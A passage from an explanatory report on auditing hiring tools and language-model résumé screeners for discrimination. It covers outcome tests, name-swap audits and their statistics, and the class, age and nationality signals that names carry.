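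Length of employment is a common substitute for ratings, but biased evaluations can affect it too, because they influence who gets dismissed. Fabris and colleagues describe the resulting feedback loop, in which screening tools learn to favor applicants who resemble the employees who stayed.

### What a tool learns from past hiring

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that whether a tool trained on biased hiring repeats the bias depends on what the tool learns to predict.

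Rambachan and Roth consider a manager who demands more of Black applicants than of white ones, and who also notices things that are not in the data, such as how people come across in an interview. The Black applicants this manager hires must then be exceptional in these unrecorded ways. An algorithm trained to predict performance from employees' records will learn that Black employees do better than their recorded qualifications suggest, and it will predict the same for Black applicants in general. Those predictions will be too high, and the more biased the manager was, the more Black applicants the algorithm will select because of this error. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

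If the algorithm instead learns to predict whom the manager hired, it inherits the manager's bias. The same happens if it learns from all applicants and counts the unhired ones as failures. Rambachan and Roth confirmed both patterns in a simulation that used records of New York police searches, not hiring data. Bias reversal also depends on an unbiased measure of performance, which employers often lack.

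The pymetrics models identify people who resemble a client's current employees, so they come closer to predicting who gets hired than who performs well. The analysis therefore gives more reason to expect inherited bias than reversed bias. Identifying such people is not quite the same as predicting who gets hired, because the models' negative examples were random people, not applicants the client had rejected.

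### The outcome test

In 1957, the economist Gary Becker proposed a test that needs no information about rejected applicants. It compares how well the people selected from each group later perform. If an employer's Black hires perform better than its white hires, this suggests that the employer held Black applicants to a higher standard.

The outcome test can mislead because a hiring bar applies to the last person selected, while a success rate is an average over everyone selected. Suppose an employer hires anyone with at least a 50% chance of doing well. Of 50 people hired from one group, 40 have a 90% chance and 10 have a 60% chance, so about 42 succeed, or 84%. Of 50 hired from another group, 10 have a 90% chance and 40 have a 60% chance, so about 33 succeed, or 66%. The outcome test would indicate that the first group faced a higher bar, although the bar was the same and the groups differ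 only in how many of their members are near it. The example also shows that perfectly calibrated scores can fail predictive parity.

Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, use two imaginary cases of police searches to show how it can mislead. In both, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% of the red drivers they search and 44% of the blue drivers. In one case officers search red drivers on weaker suspicion than blue drivers, and in the other they do the reverse. Because the search and success rates are the same in both cases, we cannot tell from them which group the officers treat worse.

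*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) extends the objection to equal opportunity and equalized odds. Error rates are also averages that include people far from the cut-off, so applying one standard to everyone will usually produce different error rates when the groups' chances of success are distributed differently. On this view, an employer treats people fairly if it holds them all to the same standard, and unequal error rates are weak evidence that it did not.

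A common bar is only as fair as the estimates behind it. Suppose a tool could not tell group B's 100 applicants apart. It would give each of them a 30% chance of success, which is correct on average. The tool would be calibrated and everyone would face the same 50% bar, but that bar would exclude all 100 applicants from group B, including the 30 who are capable. Checking for equal opportunity would detect this failure. An employer could create it deliberately by ignoring information that distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones, much as lenders who practised redlining ignored evidence that individual borrowers were creditworthy.

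Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, make the outcome test more reliable by combining it with selection rates. Their test indicates discrimination, in the sense of a higher bar, only if a group is selected less often and its selected members also succeed more often. The reasoning has two parts:

- If the group's applicants are weaker overall, a common bar would give its selected members a lower success rate. A higher success rate therefore points to a higher bar.
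- If the group's applicants are stronger overall, a common bar would give the group a higher selection rate. A lower selection rate therefore points to a higher bar.

The employer doesn't need to know which case applies, but the proof requires that one group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily as the estimated chance of success increases. This condition can fail when strong applicants are easier to tell from weak ones in one group than in the other. In a lending example from Gaebler and Goel, the lender applies the same standard to everyone, but one group receives loans less often (38% versus 50%) and repays them more often (67% versus 62%), so the test wrongly indicates discrimination. They found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law students, bail and police searches, but they did not examine hiring.

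In the example with groups A and B, the combined test does not detect bias, because 80% of those selected from each group succeed. But if the tool ranks people by accurate estimates and Gaebler and Goel's condition holds, using the same bar for both groups would have given group B a lower success rate, since its applicants are weaker overall. The equal rates therefore suggest that group B faced a higher bar. The employer could not work this out from its own records, because it would not know the base rates.

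### Accuracy and group differences in real hiring data

Few studies measure accuracy and group differences together on real applicants. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) does so with about 10,000 candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. All four authors worked for Eightfold.ai, and the study compares the company's own product, Match Score, with nine language models available in early 2025. Every model received résumés without names or other personal details.

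| | Match Score | Best language model on each measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy (ROC AUC) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy at the cut-off (F1) | 0.753 | 0.749 |
| Lowest impact ratio by race | 0.957 | 0.809 |
| Lowest impact ratio by race and sex | 0.906 | 0.773 |

ROC AUC is the chance that a model scores a random successful candidate above a random unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. F1 combines the true positive rate and the positive predictive value at one cut-off, here each model's median score. Match Score ranked candidates clearly better over the full range of scores, but it was barely ahead of GPT-4.1 at the median, the cut-off that the study used to calculate the impact ratios.

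Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that an employer need not choose between accuracy and fairness. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, mainly because the study counted candidates as "successful" if they reached an on-site interview, received an offer or were hired. It therefore measured how well each model predicted employers' decisions, and nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have performed. Match Score was trained on earlier hiring data, while the language models were not trained for the task. Anzenberg and colleagues do not say whether recruiters saw Match Score when they made the decisions. If recruiters did see it, the score may have influenced the outcomes used to evaluate it.

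The study also doesn't report true or false positive rates by group, so it cannot show whether any of the models met equal opportunity or equalized odds, even when judged against employers' decisions. Its racial comparisons depend partly on the least favoured group, which may be small. GPT-4o's lowest ratio was 0.774, for Native American candidates, but the margin of error was 0.071, so the true ratio could be above the 0.8 threshold. GPT-4o's ratio for Black candidates was 0.860.

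Researchers can also construct candidates whose relative merit is known. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, a team at Princeton collected 186 job postings and generated résumés that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones, so that one résumé in each pair was better by construction. When the résumés differed by one qualification, GPT-5 chose the better one in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written them. When they differed by three, it did so in 98% to 99%. When GPT-5 and most of the other models made errors, they usually declined to choose rather than picking the worse résumé.

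The team also assigned different races and sexes to the stronger and weaker candidates, and found that errors in favour of the weaker candidate were about equally common across groups. This compares error rates without employment records. But the team counted a candidate as better only for having more of the qualifications listed in the posting. If an employer asks for a degree that the work does not require, a model that rejects capable people without one would be marked correct.

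## The same application under a different name

A screener treats applicants equally, in the sense a name-swap experiment can test, if changing only the name on an application never changes the decision. An auditor can check this without knowing how anyone later performed, and the applicants can be fictitious. If $D(x,n)$ is the decision on application $x$ under name $n$, equal treatment requires

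$$D(x,a)=D(x,b)$$

for every application and every two names $a$ and $b$ that signal different groups. When a model's answers vary from run to run, the chance of a "yes" must be the same under both names.

Most audits report an average instead. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) defines a tool's bias as the average difference between its scores for two versions of each application, one presented as a man's and one as a woman's. For yes-or-no decisions, this average is the paired gap, the selection rate under one set of names minus the rate under the other. A paired gap of zero is a weaker condition than equal treatment, because a tool could favour one name on some applications and the other name on just as many.

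### Three similar definitions

Fairness through unawareness restricts a tool's inputs by requiring it not to use the protected trait, while equal treatment restricts its outputs. A tool with no field for race can still fail a name swap if it responds to names, and a tool that reads every name might pass if the name never affects its decisions.

Dwork and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness through Awareness*, proposed that similar people should receive similar treatment. Someone must first decide how different any two applicants are for the purposes of the job, and their chances of selection may then differ by no more than that. A name swap compares applications that differ only in the name, so the auditor doesn't have to decide how many years of experience are worth a degree. But it can miss unequal treatment of people who are merely similar. Isley and colleagues describe an Amazon hiring tool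 that penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Changing only the name leaves that word in both versions, so such a tool could pass a name-swap audit. It would fail Dwork's test if the measure of similarity treated a women's chess club as equivalent to any other chess club.

Kusner and colleagues (2017) proposed counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to stay the same in a hypothetical world where the applicant had belonged to another group and everything influenced by group membership had changed too. Suppose race affected which college an applicant attended, and a hiring tool gives extra points for some colleges. The tool passes a name-swap test, which leaves the college unchanged, but may fail under Kusner's definition, which changes the college as well. Applying that definition requires a causal model of everything race affects, which data alone can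 rarely establish. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) therefore claim only that the name swaps in *AgentFairBench*, a set of tests in hiring, lending and medical triage, change how a model perceives an applicant's group.

Equal treatment can also conflict with accurate prediction. Isley and colleagues trained a model on 1,112 applications to a master's programme to predict the scores that admissions officers had given, mostly between 10 and 17 points. They then switched each applicant's apparent gender by changing the name, pronouns, titles and gendered jobs. The model scored the male versions 0.67 points lower on average. A model with more information about applicants showed almost no gap, so the officers were probably not biased. The first model seems to have used gender as a substitute for relevant information it lacked. Equal treatment forbids this even if it improves an employer's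 predictions.

Isley and colleagues also added an artificial advantage for men to the training scores. About 91% of that advantage reappeared when they changed an application's apparent gender. A name-swap gap therefore cannot show whether biased training data or missing information caused it.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

The audit of fourteen language models by Gao and colleagues shows how to analyse a name swap. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, judged 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a white or Black name:

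| Decisions within the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same decision under both names | 22,628 |
| "Yes" only under the white name | 953 |
| "Yes" only under the Black name | 443 |

The selection rate for white names counts the pairs in which both applications got a "yes", plus the 953. The rate for Black names counts the same shared pairs, plus the 443. The shared pairs cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other, which leaves

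$$\text{paired gap} = \frac{953-443}{24{,}024} = 2.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

Only the 1,396 discordant pairs, 5.8% of the total, affect the gap. McNemar's test asks whether they favour one name more often than chance would. If the name's group made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would favour each side. With 1,396 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about $\sqrt{1396}$, or 37. Here they differ by 510. The test squares the difference and divides it by the number of discordant pairs, after subtracting 1 because counts move in whole steps while the reference curve is smooth:

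$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443} = \frac{509^2}{1396} \approx 186$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 186 is overwhelming evidence of a difference.

The two-sample z-test for selection rates would be less sensitive here because it would treat the applications as coming from 48,048 unrelated people. It would give a z of about 8, or a $\chi^2$ of about 66. Pairing removes differences in application strength, which have nothing to do with names.

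The results for GPT-5.4-mini, released in 2026, show why an auditor should report the discordant pairs as well as the gap. The model's answer was "yes" for only the white name in 871 pairs and for only the Black name in 904. The gap of 0.14 percentage points in favour of Black names could easily be due to chance (McNemar's test statistic is 0.6). But 7.4% of the pairs, more than with GPT-3.5-turbo, received different decisions even though the two applications were identical except for the name.

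Some of those differences may have nothing to do with names. Gao and colleagues report no repeat runs, and a model's answer can change even at a temperature of zero because of how the server groups requests and rounds numbers. Morla and colleagues sent the same request three times to a model at temperature zero and got two different decisions. Such random changes favour both names equally, so they don't create an average gap, but they add discordant pairs and make small gaps harder to detect. An auditor can measure them by submitting each application twice under the same name. If the decision changes in 7% of those pairs too, the names may explain none of the disagreement.

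### Related pairs and repeated tests

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao's 24,024 pairs came from 6,006 job postings, with four pairs for each, and the effect of a name might be larger for some postings than for others. In the extreme case, all four pairs for a posting would give the same result. The experiment would then contain only 6,006 independent results, and the test statistic would fall from 186 to about 46.

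Gao and colleagues checked for this with a cluster bootstrap. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their sample, allowing repeats, kept all four pairs for each posting drawn, and recalculated the gap. They repeated this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. A calculation that ignores the grouping gives almost exactly the same range, so the four pairs for each posting must have behaved nearly independently.

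Names repeat across pairs too. AgentFairBench used five names for each group, and Morla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a reaction to the group from a reaction to particular names with so few names.

Testing many models also makes false alarms more likely. If fourteen unbiased models each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1-0.95^{14}$, or 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each model's p-value must be below 0.36%. Gao's results for GPT-3.5-turbo easily meet this standard, but two of the weaker findings, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, do not. Because Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, it misses more real gaps than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that Bommasani and colleagues used, which allows a small share of findings to be false.

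### When an audit finds nothing

An audit may find no gap because none exists or because the audit tested too few pairs to detect it. Suppose an auditor tests 250 pairs and 5.8% are discordant, as with GPT-3.5-turbo. The true gap would have to be about 4 percentage points for the auditor to have an 80% chance of finding it. With 1,000 pairs, it would have to be about 2 points, and with 24,024, about 0.4. Finding no significant bias in 250 pairs would therefore be very weak evidence against a gap the size of GPT-3.5-turbo's.

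In an equivalence test, the auditor chooses the smallest gap that would matter and then tests whether the data rule out one that large. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran this test on five recent models. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models rated requests from people with Black names 0.090 points higher on average, and they used this gap as their margin. Their hiring audit found a difference of 0.047 points in the same direction on a five-point scale, which was not significant after correction for 36 comparisons. The data ruled out a difference above 0.084, and therefore an effect as large as the earlier one, but not an effect half that size.

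Vohra and Ravikiran's first estimate from the hiring rankings was too imprecise to rule out a ranking penalty of 0.067 positions, the largest in the earlier study. After seeing that result, they collected 12,000 more ranked places and could rule out any penalty above 0.052. For lending and medical triage, the limits remained at 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could still have missed a penalty as large as the earlier one.

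An auditor can also plant a disparity of known size and see whether the analysis recovers it. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 in the triage rankings, they measured 0.48. When they planted 0.10, they measured 0.08, but the margin of error included zero. Their method works for large disparities, but the disputed ones are much smaller.

### Noise across six groups

Audits that compare more than two groups can report noise as bias. Morla and colleagues found this error in an earlier draft of their paper. AgentFairBench takes a profile with no demographic information and presents it under six kinds of name: white, Black and Hispanic, each male and female. It sends each version in a separate request, which hides the comparison from the model. In hiring, the model decides whether to advance the candidate and gives a score from 0 to 100. The benchmark subtracts the lowest of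 the six scores from the highest and averages this spread over all profiles.

Scores vary from run to run, so some spread across groups is inevitable. In the earlier draft, Morla and colleagues estimated this noise by running the same application twice and taking the difference between the two scores. The spread across groups was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this as evidence of substantial disparity.

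But six scores will spread further than two even when the names have no effect. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the averages are $1.128\sigma$ for two scores and $2.534\sigma$ for six, so a completely unbiased model would produce a ratio of

$$\frac{2.534}{1.128} \approx 2.25$$

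Nearly all of the 2.4 was therefore an artefact of comparing six scores with two. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model says "yes" at random 10% of the time, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six runs include at least one disagreement 47% of the time, which is 2.6 times as often.

To correct the error, an auditor must compare the spread across six groups with the spread that noise alone would produce across six runs. Morla and colleagues applied the faulty and corrected comparisons to 40 combinations of model, domain and prompt. The faulty comparison put 32 of them above the noise level, and the corrected one put 10 above it. In those 10, the model's outputs were almost identical from run to run, so the noise estimate was close to zero and the ratio of group spread to noise was unreliable.

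Even a correct comparison of spreads can miss a small but consistent bias. Suppose a model scores every application 2 points lower under one group's names, while its scores vary by 10 points from run to run. The spread would barely change, but that group's average over many profiles would still be lower. Morla and colleagues therefore added a randomization test, which shuffles the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checks how often the shuffled group averages differ as much as the real ones. Four hiring results were statistically significant on this test after correction, though none had a spread clearly above the noise.

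This test can also miss small shifts in one group's scores. With 24 hiring profiles and two runs of each version, it had a 98% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations of the noise, but only a 66% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three runs each.

### Screeners that pass without being fair

A screener that advances everyone passes every name swap, as does one that rejects everyone. Tools close to either extreme can show only a small gap. If a tool advances 99% of applications overall, the paired gap cannot exceed 2 percentage points. In AgentFairBench, Anthropic's Haiku model advanced 99.3% of the clearly strong candidates, 50.7% of the borderline ones and 0.2% of the clearly weak ones. A name could hardly change the decision except for borderline candidates, so an audit without them would have revealed very little about the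 effect of names.

A tool can also pass a bias audit because it evaluates résumés poorly. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, asked free versions of eight AI services to rate fictitious résumés out of 100. The fast version of xAI's Grok 3 looked almost perfectly neutral. For a finance job and a human resources job, it gave all six combinations of race and gender the same average score as a résumé with no name. For a third job, it scored the named candidates up to 4.8 points lower.

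Webster then tested whether the services could distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. For the human resources job, Grok gave 92 to the human resources résumé, 92 to one from a banking call centre and 89 to one from a finance manager. ChatGPT's fast version gave the same résumés 83, 61 and 24. Grok did give a low score, 15, to a restaurant worker applying to be a finance director, but it gave 92 when the résumé included nonsensical uses of finance terms, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Its scores seem to have depended more on vocabulary than on experience.

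Webster calls this the "illusion of neutrality" and argues that audits should test competence as well as bias. The evidence comes from only a handful of résumés and three jobs, but one example is enough to show that equal treatment does not imply good judgment. Webster's claim that Grok's scores were also unstable is weaker, because the reliability measure it uses is low whenever a model gives nearly everything the same score. Grok's scores for identical résumés hardly varied.

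Even if the objection holds, Grok still treated the names equally. But an auditor can conclude less from this result, because a better version of the tool would distinguish between candidates and might then respond to their names as well. Pairs of résumés written so that one candidate is better, like those the Princeton team used, would reveal an incompetent tool.

A tool can also fail equal treatment but pass the four-fifths rule. If it advances 60% of applications under white names and 58% of the same applications under Black names, the impact ratio is 0.97, well above the 0.8 threshold. Yet for every 10,000 Black applicants, about 200 fewer would advance than if they had white names. GPT-3.5-turbo's impact ratio was about 0.98, but McNemar's test leaves almost no doubt that it favoured white names.

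The opposite case is a tool that ignores names but selects one group far less often. Suppose it rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than six months in the past five years, and accepts everyone else. Changing the name never changes the outcome. But if 30% of women and 10% of men have had such a break, the tool advances 70% of women and 90% of men, an impact ratio of 0.78. The name swap shows that the tool does not respond to names, but not whether the rule is justified.

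### Both tests on the same applicants

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues applied both tests to the same hiring task. They obtained real applications for teaching jobs at a large public school district in Texas and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. A language model read the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, summarised the candidate's qualifications, and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

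For the impact ratios, Gaebler and colleagues left the applications unchanged and tried different cut-off scores for selection. With a cut-off of 5, GPT-3.5 selected women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. With a cut-off of 4, it selected white applicants more often, and men and women about equally. With a cut-off of 3, it selected all the groups at nearly equal rates.

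These ratios were too imprecise to support firm conclusions because the sample contained only about 360 Black and 310 white applicants. If a quarter of each group deserved the top rating, chance alone could easily produce a ratio anywhere from 0.77 to 1.30. Even a precise ratio could not have shown whether GPT-3.5 favoured a group or that group's applicants were better qualified.

The team created eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They changed names, pronouns and titles, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. They also asked the models to identify the race and gender of these invented applicants, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

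Each real application now served as its own comparison, which removed differences in qualifications. The same application's rating varied by about 0.5 points between runs, but with so many versions the team expected to detect average differences as small as 0.1. The published study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), covered eleven models and found that they slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. Selection rates differed by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the highest cut-offs.

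The pattern persisted when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the prompt, removed the interviews, told GPT-3.5 to follow anti-discrimination guidelines or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. It also hardly changed when they allowed for the effects of individual names. The study did not test how well the ratings predict good teaching.

According to the study's supplement, almost every model had an impact ratio at some cut-off that could raise concerns under the four-fifths rule when it scored the unaltered applications. The ratios varied widely, largely because some models were much stricter than others. Claude Instant, for example, gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5, so its impact ratio was zero when the cut-off was 5.

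The name swap was more informative here partly because the sample was small. Impact ratios can also be precise with enough applicants, as in the pymetrics data.

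## What a name signals besides race and gender

When swapping a name changes a decision, the name caused the change, but the test does not show what about the name mattered. Someone who reads "Lakisha" or "Greg" may infer the person's class, age or nationality as well as race and sex. Class, age and nationality are possible confounds because they may change along with race or sex and could themselves cause the difference in decisions. How much they matter depends partly on which names the auditor picks.

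### How auditors choose names

In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found 89 correspondence experiments since 1970 that used names to signal race. In 37.5% of them, the researchers reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a popular book. Another 17.5% relied on published lists of popular names, which often had no data on race, and 10% gave no explanation for their choice of names. In half of the rest, the researchers used birth records alone, and in the other half they first tested how people perceived the names.

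Researchers use records to find out who has a given name. For their experiment at 108 large firms, Kline and colleagues added names from North Carolina speeding tickets to Bertrand and Mullainathan's list. They counted a name as racially distinctive if more than 90% of the people who had it were of one race. Two larger lists come from other records. Tzioumis (2018) used mortgage applications, which leave out people who never apply for a mortgage, and Rosenman and colleagues (2023) used voter files, which leave out people who are not registered to vote.

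A name swap depends on what a reader thinks on seeing the name, which neither list measures. *Signaling race, ethnicity, and gender with names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides a database of such impressions, with ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names associated with the same race and gender. An auditor can therefore use the records to find names that mostly belong to one group, and the ratings to check what else people associate with those names.

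### Distinctive names and typical ones

Most Black Americans do not have a distinctively Black name. In New York State birth records from 1994 to 2012, Gaddis found that only 18.9% of Black children had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did. The names Black mothers chose most included Anthony, Ashley, Joshua and Kayla, which white mothers also chose often.

An auditor who wants a name to signal race needs a distinctive one such as DaShawn, which few Black applicants have. More of them have typical names such as Joshua, which do not signal race. An experiment with distinctive names therefore measures the effect of a strong signal, which may differ from the average disadvantage of Black applicants.

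The same overlap makes it hard to infer real applicants' race from their names. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) cites a test of software that tries to do this. The test used the names of nearly 20,000 social science authors who had reported their own race. The tools misclassified people who identified as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African 55% to 75% of the time, but white, Chinese and Korean people less than 10% of the time. An auditor who filled in missing race data this way could get the impact ratios badly wrong.

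Weak signals can also hide discrimination. Suppose an employer contacts applicants it perceives as Black 3 percentage points less often than others, but recognises only 60% of the Black names in an experiment. If it treats the rest like white names, the measured gap will be 1.8 points. Gaddis describes three experiments comparing for-profit and non-profit colleges, run at about the same time and in many of the same cities, that reached quite different results on race. One used surnames to signal that applicants were Black, combined them with generic or white first names, and found no racial discrimination. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the names may not explain the different results.

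### Social class and mother's education

Gaddis asked 7,881 people online which race they associated with different names. The 80 Black first names included some from earlier experiments.

| Black first names | Share of responses that identified the name as Black |
|---|---|
| Without a surname | 75.0% |
| With a Black surname | 82.5% |
| With a white surname | 66.5% |
| Lowest quarter by mother's education | 91.8% |
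| Middle half by mother's education | 76.8% |
| Highest quarter by mother's education | 59.5% |

The last three rows rank names by how many of the mothers who chose them had attended college. The difference persisted when Gaddis controlled for how often Black mothers used each name. DaQuan and Jabari, for example, are equally distinctive, since about 92% of the children with either name have Black mothers. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

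Gaddis recommends using the names whose race people recognise most reliably. These names signal race more clearly, but they also tend to be ones that less educated mothers commonly give their children, so they may signal class more strongly too.

*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys with 11,530 respondents. On average, respondents thought people with Black names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. They rated Hispanic names lower still, and Asian names about as high as white ones.

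A résumé normally states the applicant's education, which might override such impressions. In the fifth survey, Crabtree and colleagues therefore told respondents whether each person had a high school diploma, a public university degree or an Ivy League degree. Respondents still assigned people with Black names to a lower class at all three levels, although the gap was much smaller for Ivy League graduates.

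These surveys show that names can suggest class, but not that employers act on this. Respondents had to answer a question about class, which a recruiter reading a résumé may never consider. In three of the surveys, respondents also answered a question about race before those about education and income, which may have encouraged them to connect race with class. Question order cannot explain the whole pattern, because the results were similar in a fourth survey with questions only about class.

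Field experiments, however, suggest that class signals have little effect on how people respond to names. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that employers inferred class from names. Mothers' education varied widely among the names they used for each race, but had no significant relationship with callbacks. Butler and Homola (2017), in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, compared responses to a large number of aliases with public records about the names, and Crabtree and colleagues cite the study as evidence that class signals did not affect people's responses. But records of mothers' education are an imperfect measure of the class that readers perceive, so these tests could miss an effect.

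### Familiarity, foreignness, age and surnames

Black names may also be less familiar to the reader. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their AgentFairBench benchmark. On a five-point scale, familiarity averaged 3.01 for the Black names and 3.95 for both the white and Hispanic names.

Unfamiliar names were not harder to pronounce, however. The volunteers found the Black names easiest to say, and the names of white men harder than average. Pronunciation might therefore explain why names of white men received the lowest scores in the benchmark's four significant hiring results. When Morla and colleagues removed every name with the surname Schroeder, including Geoffrey Schroeder, the hardest to pronounce, the direction stayed the same in three of the four results, and two of the effects grew. They consider this only weak evidence against the pronunciation explanation.

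The ten volunteers thought the Hispanic names belonged to someone born abroad in 95% of ratings, and never thought so of the white or Black names. Morla and colleagues therefore do not interpret any of their results for Hispanic names as an effect of race. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) collected 44,170 evaluations of 600 full names and found a similar pattern. Respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to think someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen than someone with a white name. They were also more likely to consider people with Asian surnames citizens if their first names were English. An employer worried about work permits might respond to these impressions of citizenship.

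Names also suggest age. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, asked 830 people about 228 first names, and their average age estimates ranged from 16 for Cayden to 67 for Deloris. Older-sounding names were more likely to sound white. Bertrand and Mullainathan took their white and Black names from the same birth years, but Johfre's participants thought the Black names belonged to significantly younger people.

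The direction of this confound depends on the employer's age preference. An employer that prefers older applicants might favour white names because they sound older, while one that avoids older applicants might do the opposite and hide part of a racial gap. Dates on a résumé should reduce either effect. Birth records alone cannot solve the problem, because names such as Anna and Catherine have been popular for so long that they sound younger than the people who have them. Johfre also included 21 names that had been disproportionately common among Black men born from 1900 to 1920, but found no name that sounded both old and Black. A name alone may therefore be unable to signal that an applicant is both older and Black.

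Surnames can strengthen or weaken all these signals. Only nine of the 1,000 most common American surnames belong mostly to Black people. About 90% of people with the surname Washington are Black, but only 53% of those with the surname Jackson are. Adding a Black surname to a white first name reduced the share of Gaddis's respondents who thought the person was white from 87.3% to 67.9%, and a Hispanic surname reduced it to 17.8%. Crabtree and Chykina (2018) add in *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies* that the chance that someone with a given surname belongs to a given race depends on who lives in the area, so the same name may be a stronger signal in one city than in another.

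### Evidence from 76 first names

If employers responded strongly to class, age or familiarity, their treatment of names should vary within each racial group, because these qualities do. Kline and colleagues could check this because their experiment at large firms used 76 first names, divided equally among white men, white women, Black men and Black women.

Each name appeared on about 1,100 applications. With contact rates near 24%, chance alone would give a name's rate a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. After removing this noise, Kline and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 1.0 point across all 76 names and 1.1 points between the four race and sex groups. The variation between groups cannot exceed the total, so the estimates must contain some error, but they imply that race and sex account for nearly all the differences between names. The differences within each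 group could easily be due to chance.

A racial difference between the names also appeared when Kline and colleagues left race out of the analysis. The names' estimated contact rates fell mainly into two clusters, at 22.6% and 24.4%. The 1.8-point difference between the clusters is close to the racial gap of 2.1 points.

These results make it unlikely that a few odd names produced the gap. They also count against any confound that varies a lot among names of the same race, but they cannot rule out one that nearly all the Black names share. If employers thought every distinctively Black name sounded equally working-class, they would contact all those applicants at the same lower rate, and race would still predict the rates perfectly. Kline and colleagues acknowledge that such a feature could be the real cause.

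Kline and colleagues interpret the 2022 surveys as showing that perceived class varies about as much within races as between them. If so, and if class caused the whole 2.1-point racial gap in contact rates, the rates for names of the same race should have a standard deviation of about 1 point. The researchers found almost no such variation, which is good evidence against class as the main cause of the gap.

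But Crabtree and colleagues, describing the same ratings, write that most of the white names do not overlap with most of the Black names in perceived class. If the two averages were four standard deviations apart, for example, class could cause the whole gap while producing a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points among names of the same race. An experiment with 1.3 points of noise per name could easily miss variation that small. The 76 names therefore provide weaker evidence against a shared class signal than against the other confounds.

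### What models infer from a name

Language models may not respond to names as employers do. Morla and colleagues gave four models from three vendors the 30 AgentFairBench names, without any application, and asked what each name suggested. Every model identified the intended race every time, but they disagreed about class. One model rated 93% of the Black names as lower-status, while Alibaba's Qwen rated none that way. No model rated a white name as lower-status. The ten human volunteers rated the Black names as lower-status 56% of the time.

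The same list of names can therefore carry a strong class signal for one model and none for another. An auditor cannot use human ratings to determine whether a given model picks up the signal. Asking the model about class is an imperfect substitute, because its answers may include an association that would not affect how it judges a résumé.

A model may not infer race from a name either unless someone asks it to. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three models a user's first name along with a request for advice, then asked them to infer the user's race. With Black names, the answer was "Black" only 4.7% to 11.2% of the time for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 and 8.6% to 35.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, depending on the list of names. These results probably differ from AgentFairBench's because Morla and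 colleagues showed full names such as Jamal Washington on their own, while Tonneau and colleagues used first names inside longer prompts and allowed the answer "unknown".

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether models that associate a name with status also use it in decisions. The study used ten Chilean surnames associated with the elite, ten common ones and ten rare ones. Eight models first divided 100 points among possible status levels for each surname. They then scored otherwise identical candidates for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid.

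On average, the models gave elite surnames between 6 and 62 more high-status points than common ones. Surnames had close to no effect on decisions for most models, and for five of them the data ruled out a difference larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. Models that linked surnames more strongly to status did not show reliably larger effects on decisions, although eight models are too few to measure that relationship precisely. Most of the candidate profiles came with explicit scoring weights, which may have reduced the surname's influence compared with an ordinary hiring prompt.

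### Rare names, famous names and names from earlier tests

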